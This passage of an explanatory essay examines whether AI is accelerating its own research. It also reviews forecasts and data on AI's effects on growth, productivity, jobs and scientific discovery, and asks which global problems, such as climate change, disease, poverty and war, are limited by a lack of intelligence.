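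Each estimate above corresponds to a value of g. METR's estimate of 1.9 means the rate has risen by 90 percent. If AI accounts for 80 percent of that rise, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level, which corresponds to a g of about 0.4.

| Estimate | Approximate g | Speed compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Naam: the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
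| METR's assessment of Anthropic: AI's share of the acceleration | 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues: 9 percent a point against a threshold of 15 | 0.6 | 2.5 times |

The ends of METR's confidence interval give values of g between about 0.3 and 0.6. All of these values are below 1, so Anthropic's faster progress is consistent with a loop that can't sustain itself. But Naam's estimate looks too low if METR is right about AI's contribution. The two estimates would be easier to reconcile if much of the speed-up was a one-off gain from giving every researcher a good coding agent.

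The calculation for Anthropic assumes that the loop has settled, but it may not have. A loop above the threshold would also pass through a doubled rate on its way to higher ones. METR's earlier period already included some help from AI, which would make the true value of g higher. The value of g can also change as models improve. If it rose from 0.5 to 0.8, Anthropic would make about as much progress in one year as it would in five years without feedback, and the loop would still be below the threshold.

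### What would settle the question

To isolate how much a new model adds to research, a company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same computing budget, and compare their results. If the newer model scored five points higher on the ECI, it would have to roughly double a team's research output to reach Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. Anthropic's staff reported a doubling within a few months, but in informal polls about their own work. If the productivity of the company's research as a whole had doubled, and the newer model was less than about five points ahead, the loop would already be above the threshold.

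The rate of progress over the next year will also be informative. The acceleration should level off if Naam or Lambert is right, but if the loop is close to running away, the rate should keep rising even without faster growth in staff and computing. AI companies have recently tripled both about every year, so outsiders need to know how much of any further acceleration comes from that growth. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

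Repeated shadow evaluations would show whether AI is learning to do research without human judgment. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses a similar method with newer models, including Claude Fable 5. Scientists grade three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which model wrote each one. If agents began to pass such tests regularly, there would be much less reason to think the loop is weak.

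Companies could provide some of this evidence without revealing their methods to rivals. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. The answers would help show whether computing power limits AI research.

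## What forecasts and economic data show so far

Evidence about AI's effect on the wider economy is mostly public, although much of the best evidence about its effect on AI research stays inside a few companies. Hundreds of people have made numerical forecasts of AI's effect on growth and jobs, and government statisticians publish new figures every month. Both the forecasts and the figures describe an economy that AI has changed only slightly.

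### What five groups expect

The most detailed forecasts come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

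Each person first assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. AI counted as able to do something only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people can.

| Scenario | What AI can do | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Reviews research like a capable PhD student and does half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% | 45% | 41% |
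| Moderate | Does almost all programming jobs that take five days, speeds up research on solar cells, and drives taxis anywhere a person could | 47% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, cuts years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory | 14% | 13% | 18% |

The AI experts (company employees and policy researchers) gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62 percent chance, almost the same as the economists did.

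The survey closed before the mathematical results of autumn 2026. AI's present abilities don't fit any one scenario. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours seem to fit the rapid scenario. But in OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, AI works reliably only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, which is less than even the slow scenario describes.

The participants then forecast economic growth, both overall and on the assumption that the rapid scenario happens. These are the median forecasts for yearly growth in American GDP:

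| Group | Late 2020s, overall | Late 2020s, rapid AI | Late 2040s, overall | Late 2040s, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall forecast of 2.5 percent growth is a little higher than the roughly 2 percent that most government agencies and banks expect for the late 2020s. Even for a scenario in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work, no group's median forecast is close to explosive growth of 20 to 30 percent a year. The economists' forecast for that scenario is also below the 4 to 5 percent that Moll and Imas use as a baseline.

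An extra percentage point of annual growth would make the American economy 25 percent larger in 2050 in the rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast. They expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 percent to about 58 percent by then overall, and to 55 percent with rapid AI. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that seven-point fall to AI, which amounts to about 10 million jobs. In the same scenario, the richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of the country's wealth, up from 71 percent in 2023. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the United States last had that much inequality in 1939, and last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent between 1992 and 2001.

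In their written explanations, the economists mostly repeat the arguments for slow diffusion and bottlenecks. They add that power stations and data centres take years to build, and that an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars may cancel out some of AI's benefits.

These medians call for some caution. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the list of famous ones. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled the answers towards the historical average. The economists were also very uncertain, with a typical 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent annual growth for the late 2040s with rapid AI.

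### What the experts disagree about

One might expect the optimists about growth to be the people who think powerful AI will arrive soon. Tom Cunningham, now at METR, argued in 2025 that disagreement about AI's economic effects came mainly from disagreement about how fast AI would improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts:

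| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, given a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, given a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy accounts for about 50 times as much of the variation as disagreement about when it will arrive.

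The economists disagreed about the pace of AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than about a 7 percent chance, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But someone who expects rapid AI to add one percentage point to growth should raise their growth forecast by only 0.13 points if they raise its probability from 7 to 20 percent. The economists' forecasts for growth with rapid AI differed by much more than that, with the middle half ranging from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

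This result depends on who took part. For someone who thinks rapid AI would bring growth of 30 percent, the same change in probability would add more than 3 points, so the pace of AI would matter a great deal. Participants may also have imagined different things when they read the rapid scenario, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may have been about AI. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because the written answers suggest that people interpreted the scenarios similarly.

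The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a three-year project that surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers every month. When its members answered questions similar to the main study's in February 2026, they thought rapid AI progress was more likely than the main study's participants had, but they gave almost the same economic forecasts.

### Whether good forecasters of AI can forecast growth

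Forecasters with excellent general records have done badly on AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one. One miss proves little, since events with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 tries, but it should change how much people trust competing views. Anyone who put the chance at 50 percent gave about 22 times as much probability to what happened. Someone who had considered the superforecasters ten times as credible about AI as that person should now consider them only about half as credible as that person.

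Surveys of AI researchers show the same trend. Sarma and colleagues report that the researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Forecasters who weigh the evidence well should revise their dates in both directions, so when nearly all the revisions are toward earlier dates, the previous forecasts were probably too cautious.

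Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario held up much better. The AI Futures Project, which he now leads, points out that the scenario anticipated $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports more than a year before ChatGPT. Luck may explain some of this success, because many people have predicted the future of AI and the public remembers the ones who turned out to be right. But the scenario made many specific predictions, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

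Success at forecasting AI's abilities is only weak evidence that someone can forecast economic growth. Predicting growth also requires knowing how quickly companies will use those abilities and which tasks will remain bottlenecks. A forecaster with a 90 percent chance of being right about the technology and a 30 percent chance of being right about the rest has only a 27 percent chance of being right about both. Kokotajlo, for example, was less accurate about AI's effects on society than about AI itself.

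The superforecasters' mistake about mathematics likewise does little to directly undermine their growth forecast. Even if the rapid scenario were certain, growth in the late 2020s would be 3.7 percent by their own estimates, instead of 2.5 percent.

A bigger worry is that superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened before, which may be why they underestimated AI at the Olympiad. Economists who note that no advanced country has sustained double-digit growth are reasoning the same way. This method works well until something unprecedented happens, and nobody has a track record of forecasting growth in an economy with AI that can do most jobs. Sarma and colleagues note that even for forecasts of AI's abilities, there are few results to check so far.

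### Productivity before and after ChatGPT

If AI is making workers more productive, output per hour of work should rise. In American business, it rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026). That is close to the 2 percent a year that economists in the forecasting study expected, and well below the 3.2 percent they expected if AI progressed rapidly.

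The third quarter alone looked much better, with productivity growing at an annual rate of 3.6 percent. But quarterly figures are volatile, as Mutikani notes in the Reuters article *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. The Bureau also revised its second-quarter estimate from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, a change of 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than most estimates of AI's yearly contribution.

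US labour productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Workers now produce almost 5 percent more per hour than they would have if the earlier rate had continued.

The recent pickup in U.S. productivity began about three years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't explain all of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably has older causes, but they expect large and lasting effects eventually. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai in July that AI might have contributed about half a percentage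 point in total since 2019, or roughly a tenth of the improvement. Furman thinks AI could help raise productivity growth from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year, but he doesn't expect the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. Output per hour can rise because companies buy more equipment, so he looked for growth in total factor productivity. He found that it did not contribute to the gains of 2024 and 2025 and that it fell in early 2026, though he was speaking before the strong third quarter. Alex Imas has become less sceptical, writing in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that large upward revisions to the national figures had begun to show signs of AI.

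The signs are clearest in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Output per worker there grew by 13.7 percent in the year to mid-2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average American worker, so the sector accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. Six extra points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to growth in the whole economy. Some of the extra growth may come from new data centres rather than better tools for workers, because a data centre produces a great deal with very few employees.

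### Growth from building data centres

AI also affects growth through the money companies spend on it. In October 2026 American companies were spending on data centre construction at a record annual rate of $105.2 billion, nearly double the rate a year earlier, according to the Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). bdnews24's *US growth boosted by AI, but no sign of a turning point* (2026) reports that growth would look weak without business investment.

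This spending doesn't show that AI makes anyone more productive. If a company spent $10 billion on a data centre that nobody ever used, GDP would still rise during construction. GDP excludes imports, so if $6 billion went on foreign chips, the direct effect would be a $4 billion rise. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) finds that AI investment gave American demand an outsized boost in the first nine months of 2025, but contributed less to growth after subtracting imported hardware. The paper roughly estimates that the services AI data centres sell could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment has.

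A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) suggests ways to tell whether growth still comes mainly from investment or AI has begun to transform the wider economy. It found only limited signs of such a transformation in output and jobs, although share prices had reacted strongly to news about AI. Carollo and colleagues found that the AI building boom had made memory chips and some other goods expensive enough to push up inflation, so slightly higher prices have been one of AI's first measurable effects on most Americans.

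Separating AI's contribution from everything else will remain hard because national accounts sort output by industry, and AI is not a separate industry. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates American GDP, examines in *Early Estimates of AI’s Economic Impact* whether statisticians need new methods or just better data on a few areas.

### Jobs

American unemployment fell to 4 percent in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) explains that with less immigration and many people retiring, the economy may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Employers have added an average of 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, far more than the 9,700 a month of 2025 but less than half the rate of 2023 and 2024. AI has created some of the new jobs, since data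 centres need builders and factory-made equipment.

Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. His deadline is years away, but so far unemployment has not moved towards that range.

National totals could hide serious harm to particular groups. Karger and colleagues review the conflicting research on this. In American data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent relative to other workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but it was no worse in companies that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Another study found that wages in the exposed sectors had not fallen, although wages normally fall when employers need fewer people. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* concludes that the evidence is inconclusive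 and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. Carollo and colleagues think that AI is having some effect on young workers and a few occupations, but that most of the change is still to come.

### What happened to programmers

Controlled experiments can measure AI's effect on a task much more directly than national statistics can. Researchers randomly choose which workers can use AI, or for which tasks, and compare the results. METR did this with experienced open-source programmers in the first half of 2025 and found that AI made them about 20 percent slower (METR 2026).

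METR started a larger experiment that August with newer tools, but came to consider the results unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any work without AI. The people who gain most from AI have the most reason to refuse, so the experiment probably underestimates the gain. Suppose half of all programmers work twice as fast with AI and the other half gain nothing. If everyone in the faster half refused, the experiment would find no gain.

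Their refusal is evidence that programmers value AI, but they may be wrong about how much it helps. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found that they also perceived larger productivity gains from AI than were measured. Most of their companies used AI, though not very deeply.

Software is the best place to look for AI's effects, because AI now writes most code. The amount of code has grown, as the eightfold increase among Anthropic's engineers shows, but the amount of useful software has probably grown less. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, reported that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the projects' automatic tests. Models have improved since then, but the result shows why lines of code are a poor measure of output.

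Software prices have risen, too. If AI had made software much cheaper to produce, competition should eventually bring prices down. Carollo and colleagues suggest that software may cost more partly because companies have added AI features to it, so customers may be getting a better product. As Narayanan has observed, companies have mostly kept their engineers. AI has changed software engineering more than any other occupation. Engineers' daily work is very different and beginners' prospects are somewhat worse, but the job is not close to disappearing.

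### Discoveries

Economic statistics would miss a scientific breakthrough that has not yet become a product, so METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) counted discoveries directly. It used only public records to look for changes in the pace of discovery in three areas after January 2026.

Discoveries of security flaws in software had accelerated sharply. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 from January to early August 2026. AI had found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft was disclosing flaws at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate. By one count, the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used rose by only 10 percent in half a year, while the total number of reported flaws rose by 45 percent. The difference may mean that many of the flaws AI finds are less important, or only that attackers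 need time to catch up.

METR saw a likely but weaker acceleration in mathematics. Researchers posted 743 combinatorics papers in July, about twice as many as in January. AI had also helped solve three problems from well-known lists during 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, but METR considered this weak evidence, partly because such lists are short. Mathematicians had by then solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 26 years. AI then helped solve two more within about three months, so the evidence of acceleration in mathematics is now far stronger.

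METR found that gains in the efficiency of algorithms had not clearly accelerated. The chess program Stockfish, for example, was improving at its usual pace, and Gurobi, a program for planning and scheduling problems, seemed to be improving more slowly than before. This surprised METR, because AI had set several records on individual problems. METR suggests that fields may differ because companies spent far more on finding security flaws, because AI is better suited to that work, or because AI companies are keeping their best algorithms secret. Secrecy would fit METR's later finding that Anthropic's own progress had roughly doubled.

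The study can show that a field is producing discoveries faster, but not how much those discoveries are worth. It also covers fields where results are easy to count and check, which is harder to do in most of biology, medicine and social science.

### Whether AI could slow science

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that AI might slow science down. They distinguish production (the number of papers) from progress (what people come to understand). Production has grown enormously for decades while progress, by several measures, has not. They compare AI to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the traffic jam. If scientists already struggle to read, check and absorb one another's work, more papers will add to the backlog. They also fear that researchers will settle for AI models that predict well and stop looking for explanations. A wrong theory can still predict well,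 as it did for ancient astronomers who predicted the positions of the planets quite accurately while believing that everything revolved around the Earth.

Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them important, and a scientist has time to read 200 chosen at random. She finds 20 important papers. AI then doubles the total to 2,000 and raises the number of important ones to 120. She still reads 200 at random but now finds only 12 important ones, even though the field has made more discoveries. The argument fails if AI also helps her choose what to read, or if important results stand out without help.

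Data on research papers offer some support for the worry. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that the number of papers scientists posted online had grown fastest in AI research. Papers contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before ChatGPT, and the theorems had no fewer errors. Each scientist was publishing more papers on average, but mostly because co-authorship had become more common.

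Brand finished this analysis in June, before the largest mathematical results. Those results are strong evidence against the idea that AI slows mathematics, where a computer can do much of the checking. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more plausible in fields where claims can only be checked by repeating long experiments. Counts of papers can't show who is right there, because both they and the optimists expect more papers.

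### Why slow statistics fit two different futures

In April, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI ability it examined. The contrast with the productivity figures counts heavily against predictions of an immediate boom, but it fits both a gradual path and a jump that has not yet begun.

Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in 2026. Its contribution would then rise by 0.1 points every year in a gradual future, or double every year in an accelerating one.

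| Year | AI's contribution if gradual | AI's contribution if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2027 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2028 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2029 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2030 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 2031 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

Even in 2029, the two paths differ by only 0.4 points, less than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revision to a single quarter in 2026. By 2031, the difference would be obvious. The doubling is an assumption and would have to stop eventually, but we can't rule it out from today's figures.

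Productivity gains may also be delayed, because companies that adopt a complicated technology first spend time and money on training and reorganisation. Their measured productivity may fall before it rises, a pattern economists call a J-curve. Furman thinks some companies are in the dip now, having hired people to explore AI but gained little so far. Most have not yet used AI on a large scale, and perhaps a tenth have learned to gain a lot from it. If he is right, productivity could rise for years as the others catch up, even if AI itself stopped improving.

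The J-curve can also become an excuse, because believers can interpret any disappointing figure as the bottom of the curve. *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva*, an essay in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, argues that a slow response proves neither that a technology has failed nor that a leap is coming. It suggests watching companies outside the technology industry. If hospitals, banks and builders began to raise their output per worker much faster than before, that would be a sign of a broad acceleration, and it could appear before the acceleration was obvious in national totals.

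## Which of the world's problems are held back by a lack of intelligence

Even if AI makes people much richer, that won't settle whether it can end wars or stop global warming. People who hope superintelligence will solve humanity's main problems assume that these problems persist because nobody is clever enough to solve them. This is plausible for Alzheimer's disease, whose causes researchers still don't fully understand. It is much less plausible for malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year even though bed nets that could prevent many of those deaths cost only a few dollars each.

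### The marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei suggests a way to tell such cases apart. Economists use the term "marginal return" for the extra output a business gets from one more worker or machine when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence: how much would being smarter help with a given task, and how soon? He lists five things that limit progress once intelligence is plentiful:

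| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the physical world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Complexity | Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers |
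| Human constraints | Regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight |
| Physical law | Nothing can travel faster than light |

Amodei treats physical law as absolute, but he thinks a clever enough system could gradually find ways around many of the other limits on progress. For example, it might invent a laboratory test that replaces experiments on animals. Suppose a project needs four years of thinking and six years of building. Unlimited intelligence would eliminate the thinking time, leaving six years. If it also found a design that could be built in two years, the whole project would take two. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about how often it could shorten the physical work as well as the thinking.

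Even where intelligence is the limit, the more restricted AI that Aguirre and others propose may be enough.

### Climate change

Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, thinks the world already knows what to do about climate change. In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, Friedman (2026) imagines people in 2035 switching on a superintelligence that cost $15 trillion. When they ask it how to live longer, more prosperous lives, it tells them to stop burning fossil fuels and adds that they have had the plan since the early 2020s. Friedman calls climate change a "willpower problem" and recommends measures that other countries already use, such as Singapore's carbon tax and China's long-distance power lines.

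The figures for electricity support him. More than 90 percent of the large renewable power projects completed in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil fuel plants in the same markets, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2026). Batteries cost 75 percent less than in 2015, and about a quarter of the cars sold in 2025 were electric, according to the IEA's *Deployment of clean energy technologies, materials and fuels*. (The IEA is the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy.)

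Greenhouse gas emissions have not yet clearly begun to fall. The world emitted about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, almost exactly as much as in 2024. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that emissions fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035 in the United Nations' most ambitious scenario, but governments have pledged cuts that would amount to only 11 to 15 percent. Current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and the pledges would reduce that only to 2.6°C.

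Recent events also suggest that motivation matters. *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026) reports that many countries are switching to electricity to protect themselves against the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, a major shipping route for oil and gas. They could have bought much the same technology before the crisis began. But even during the crisis, November's UN climate summit failed to adopt a goal for electrification.

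Willpower alone isn't enough, though, because even a determined government needs money and time to build. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including renewables, batteries and data centres, are waiting to connect to electricity grids, according to WAM's *IEA: Global electricity demand to surge by 2030* (2026). Better grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them. In *Artificial intelligence*, the IEA estimates that existing AI applications could free up 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity if the electricity industry adopted them widely.

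Friedman also argues that building a superintelligence makes the climate worse. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 1.5 percent of the world's total, and the IEA expects that to roughly double by 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres will emit about 350 million tonnes a year in 2035, equal to 0.6 percent of current global emissions. By then, well-documented uses of AI could save 13 exajoules of energy a year, almost four times the electricity that data centres are likely to use in 2030.

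These savings are far from certain. Energy companies say that a lack of digital skills is the biggest obstacle to using more AI. Some savings might also disappear if, for example, people switched from trains and buses to driverless cars. But AI's own emissions are too small to determine whether the world meets its climate goals, though they matter more in some countries. Data centres will account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand up to 2030. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's, because of higher electricity demand and a revival of coal power, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

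More intelligence could help most where cheap technology doesn't exist yet. Steel made with hydrogen could become competitive in the United States, China and India, but in Europe and Japan it would still cost 50 to 80 percent more to make than elsewhere, according to REGlobal. Carbon removal is a much larger challenge, because people would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century to bring warming back to 1.5°C. At $300 a tonne, that would cost $96 trillion, close to a year of the world's output, compared with $9.6 trillion at $30 a tonne.

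A superintelligence might find a way to remove carbon at that cost, but so might chemists using AI designed to search for new materials. Neither could decide who should pay for it, or persuade a government to close a coal plant that still makes money and employs voters.

### Disease and ageing

A lack of knowledge much more clearly holds back medicine. Alzheimer's disease, for example, remains uncured because nobody knows how to cure it, not because governments refuse to pay for a cure.

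DeepMind's AlphaFold shows how much a specialised AI can contribute. Biologists had spent half a century working out the shapes of about 200,000 proteins by experiment, and a single protein could take years. In 2022 DeepMind released predicted shapes for more than 200 million, nearly every known protein. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

AlphaFold succeeded partly because it could learn from protein shapes that biologists had already measured. Researchers have no comparable data on how hundreds of thousands of molecules affect people over many years. This is why Amodei wants AI to be a "virtual biologist" that runs experiments to produce new data, as well as analysing existing data.

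AI-designed drugs have been tested in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for treating a fatal lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design a drug for that target, rentosertib. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than at the start, while those on a placebo lost 20 millilitres. The groups had only about 18 patients each, so the result needs confirmation in a larger trial. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a drug candidate, which it chose in early 2021, but it didn't publish the trial's results until 2025.

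Madura Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group studied how AI-discovered drugs had done in clinical trials up to 2023. In the first stage, which mainly tests safety, 80 to 90 percent had succeeded, compared with about half of drugs in general. In the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent had succeeded, no better than usual, though very few had got that far. AI seemed to be good at designing safe molecules but not yet at predicting which ones would work.

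Predicting which drugs will work would be more valuable than designing drugs faster. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and seven to test, and only one in ten of the drugs that enter trials succeeds. If AI made discovery instant, a drug would still take seven years. If AI could instead predict success accurately enough to raise the rate to five in ten, the same number of trials would produce five times as many treatments.

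This kind of foresight might require an AI that understands the human body far better than any person does, so medicine offers one of the better arguments for superintelligence. But the AI would have to learn from experiments, which take time. Ageing is the hardest case, since testing whether a drug extends human life could take decades. Amodei thinks researchers most need a reliable biological measure of ageing, so they could tell within months or years whether a treatment was working.

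Amodei also points out that, unlike many other inventions, a medicine usually reaches patients once companies have developed it. This is much more true in rich countries than in poor ones. Tuberculosis still kills about 1.2 million people a year, although antibiotics have been able to cure it since the 1950s. Some people also refuse treatments that work. Amodei worries about this "opt-out problem" but doesn't think it would be right to force them.

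### Extreme poverty

About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty. Much of what would help them is cheap and well tested. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has estimated that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. Yet the world spends only about $4 billion a year fighting malaria, less than half of what the World Health Organization says is needed. In 2025 the United States closed its main aid agency, USAID, though no new evidence had shown that bed nets don't work.

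Money is not an insurmountable obstacle either. If people in extreme poverty fell short of the threshold by an average of $1 a day, making up the difference would cost about $290 billion a year. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75 percent more in 2026. Governments would still have to find the people who need the money, get it past corrupt officials, and keep paying until incomes rose.

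Fairly simple AI can already help to find the people who need aid. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's government used satellite images and mobile phone records to decide who should receive emergency cash payments. Emily Aiken and colleagues found that this method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the other options the government had considered, which selected people by where they lived.

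Some of the greatest successes against disease have needed persistence more than brilliance. Guinea worm, a painful parasite that spreads through drinking water, infected about 3.5 million people a year in the mid-1980s. In 2024 there were 15 human cases. Health workers achieved this without a vaccine or drug, by teaching people to filter their water and keep infected people away from ponds. Polio is also close to eradication, but the wild virus survives in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, where conflict and distrust keep vaccinators from reaching some children.

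Better technology could make such campaigns much easier. Amodei gives the example of a one-time malaria vaccine, which would be far simpler to deliver than treatment for every infection. Scientists might also alter mosquitoes so that they can't carry the disease. Researchers are already working on both ideas, so neither clearly requires a superintelligence.

Making a whole country rich is harder, and here people do lack knowledge. Economists still disagree about why other poor countries couldn't copy East Asia's rapid growth. Amodei thinks AI advisers could do at least as well as the officials who planned that growth, but he doubts that governments will hand over economic policy to an AI, and doesn't think they should. Ministers who profit from corruption also have little reason to take good advice. AI could even make development harder, because poor countries have often grown by exporting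 goods made with cheap labour, and robots may soon make those goods more cheaply.

### War

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946. Amodei's low confidence about peace makes sense, because an enemy, unlike a virus, can have its own AI. If both sides in a war become more intelligent, they may both become more dangerous without either gaining an advantage.

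In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why countries fight, given that war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute territory worth 100 points to each. A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 points by fighting. A can then expect 50 points from a war and B can expect 30. Any split of the territory that gives A between 50 and 70 points would therefore be better for both than war.

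They might still fight because they misjudge their chances. If A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, it will demand at least 70 points. If B thinks its own chance is 70 percent, it will offer A no more than 40. An accurate estimate that both sides trusted could prevent this war. But each side would have to reveal its military secrets to whoever made the estimate, and each has an incentive to exaggerate its strength.

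Another reason is that one side can't trust the other to keep a promise. Suppose B is building up its army, so A's chance of winning a war will soon fall from 60 to 20 percent. B offers A 70 points now and promises never to ask for them back. But once B is stronger, it could force A to accept as little as 10, so A may prefer to fight now. Both countries may understand the situation perfectly, so better analysis alone would not help. They need a way to make the promise binding, such as inspectors, allies or a buffer zone.

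Narrower AI can help monitor a ceasefire by searching satellite images for troops and weapons. A superintelligence might design inspections that prove a country is keeping its word without revealing its secrets. But some people start wars because they want to rule others or expect to profit, and a better plan for peace would not give them what they want.

### The case against counting on superintelligence

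The philosopher Tanya de Villiers-Botha argues in *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) that problems such as poverty and climate change are difficult partly because many people would have to act against their own short-term interests. She writes that a solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone, and require no more time or money than people have. Such a solution may not exist, and if it doesn't, no amount of intelligence would find it.

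De Villiers-Botha, like Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that intelligence has many dimensions. A machine with the greatest possible ability in all of them might solve anything solvable, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might take too long to find its answers. A superintelligence that was useful soon would have to be more limited, and its makers would have to choose the right abilities to give it. She complains that enthusiasts rarely explain which abilities those are or how they would end poverty.

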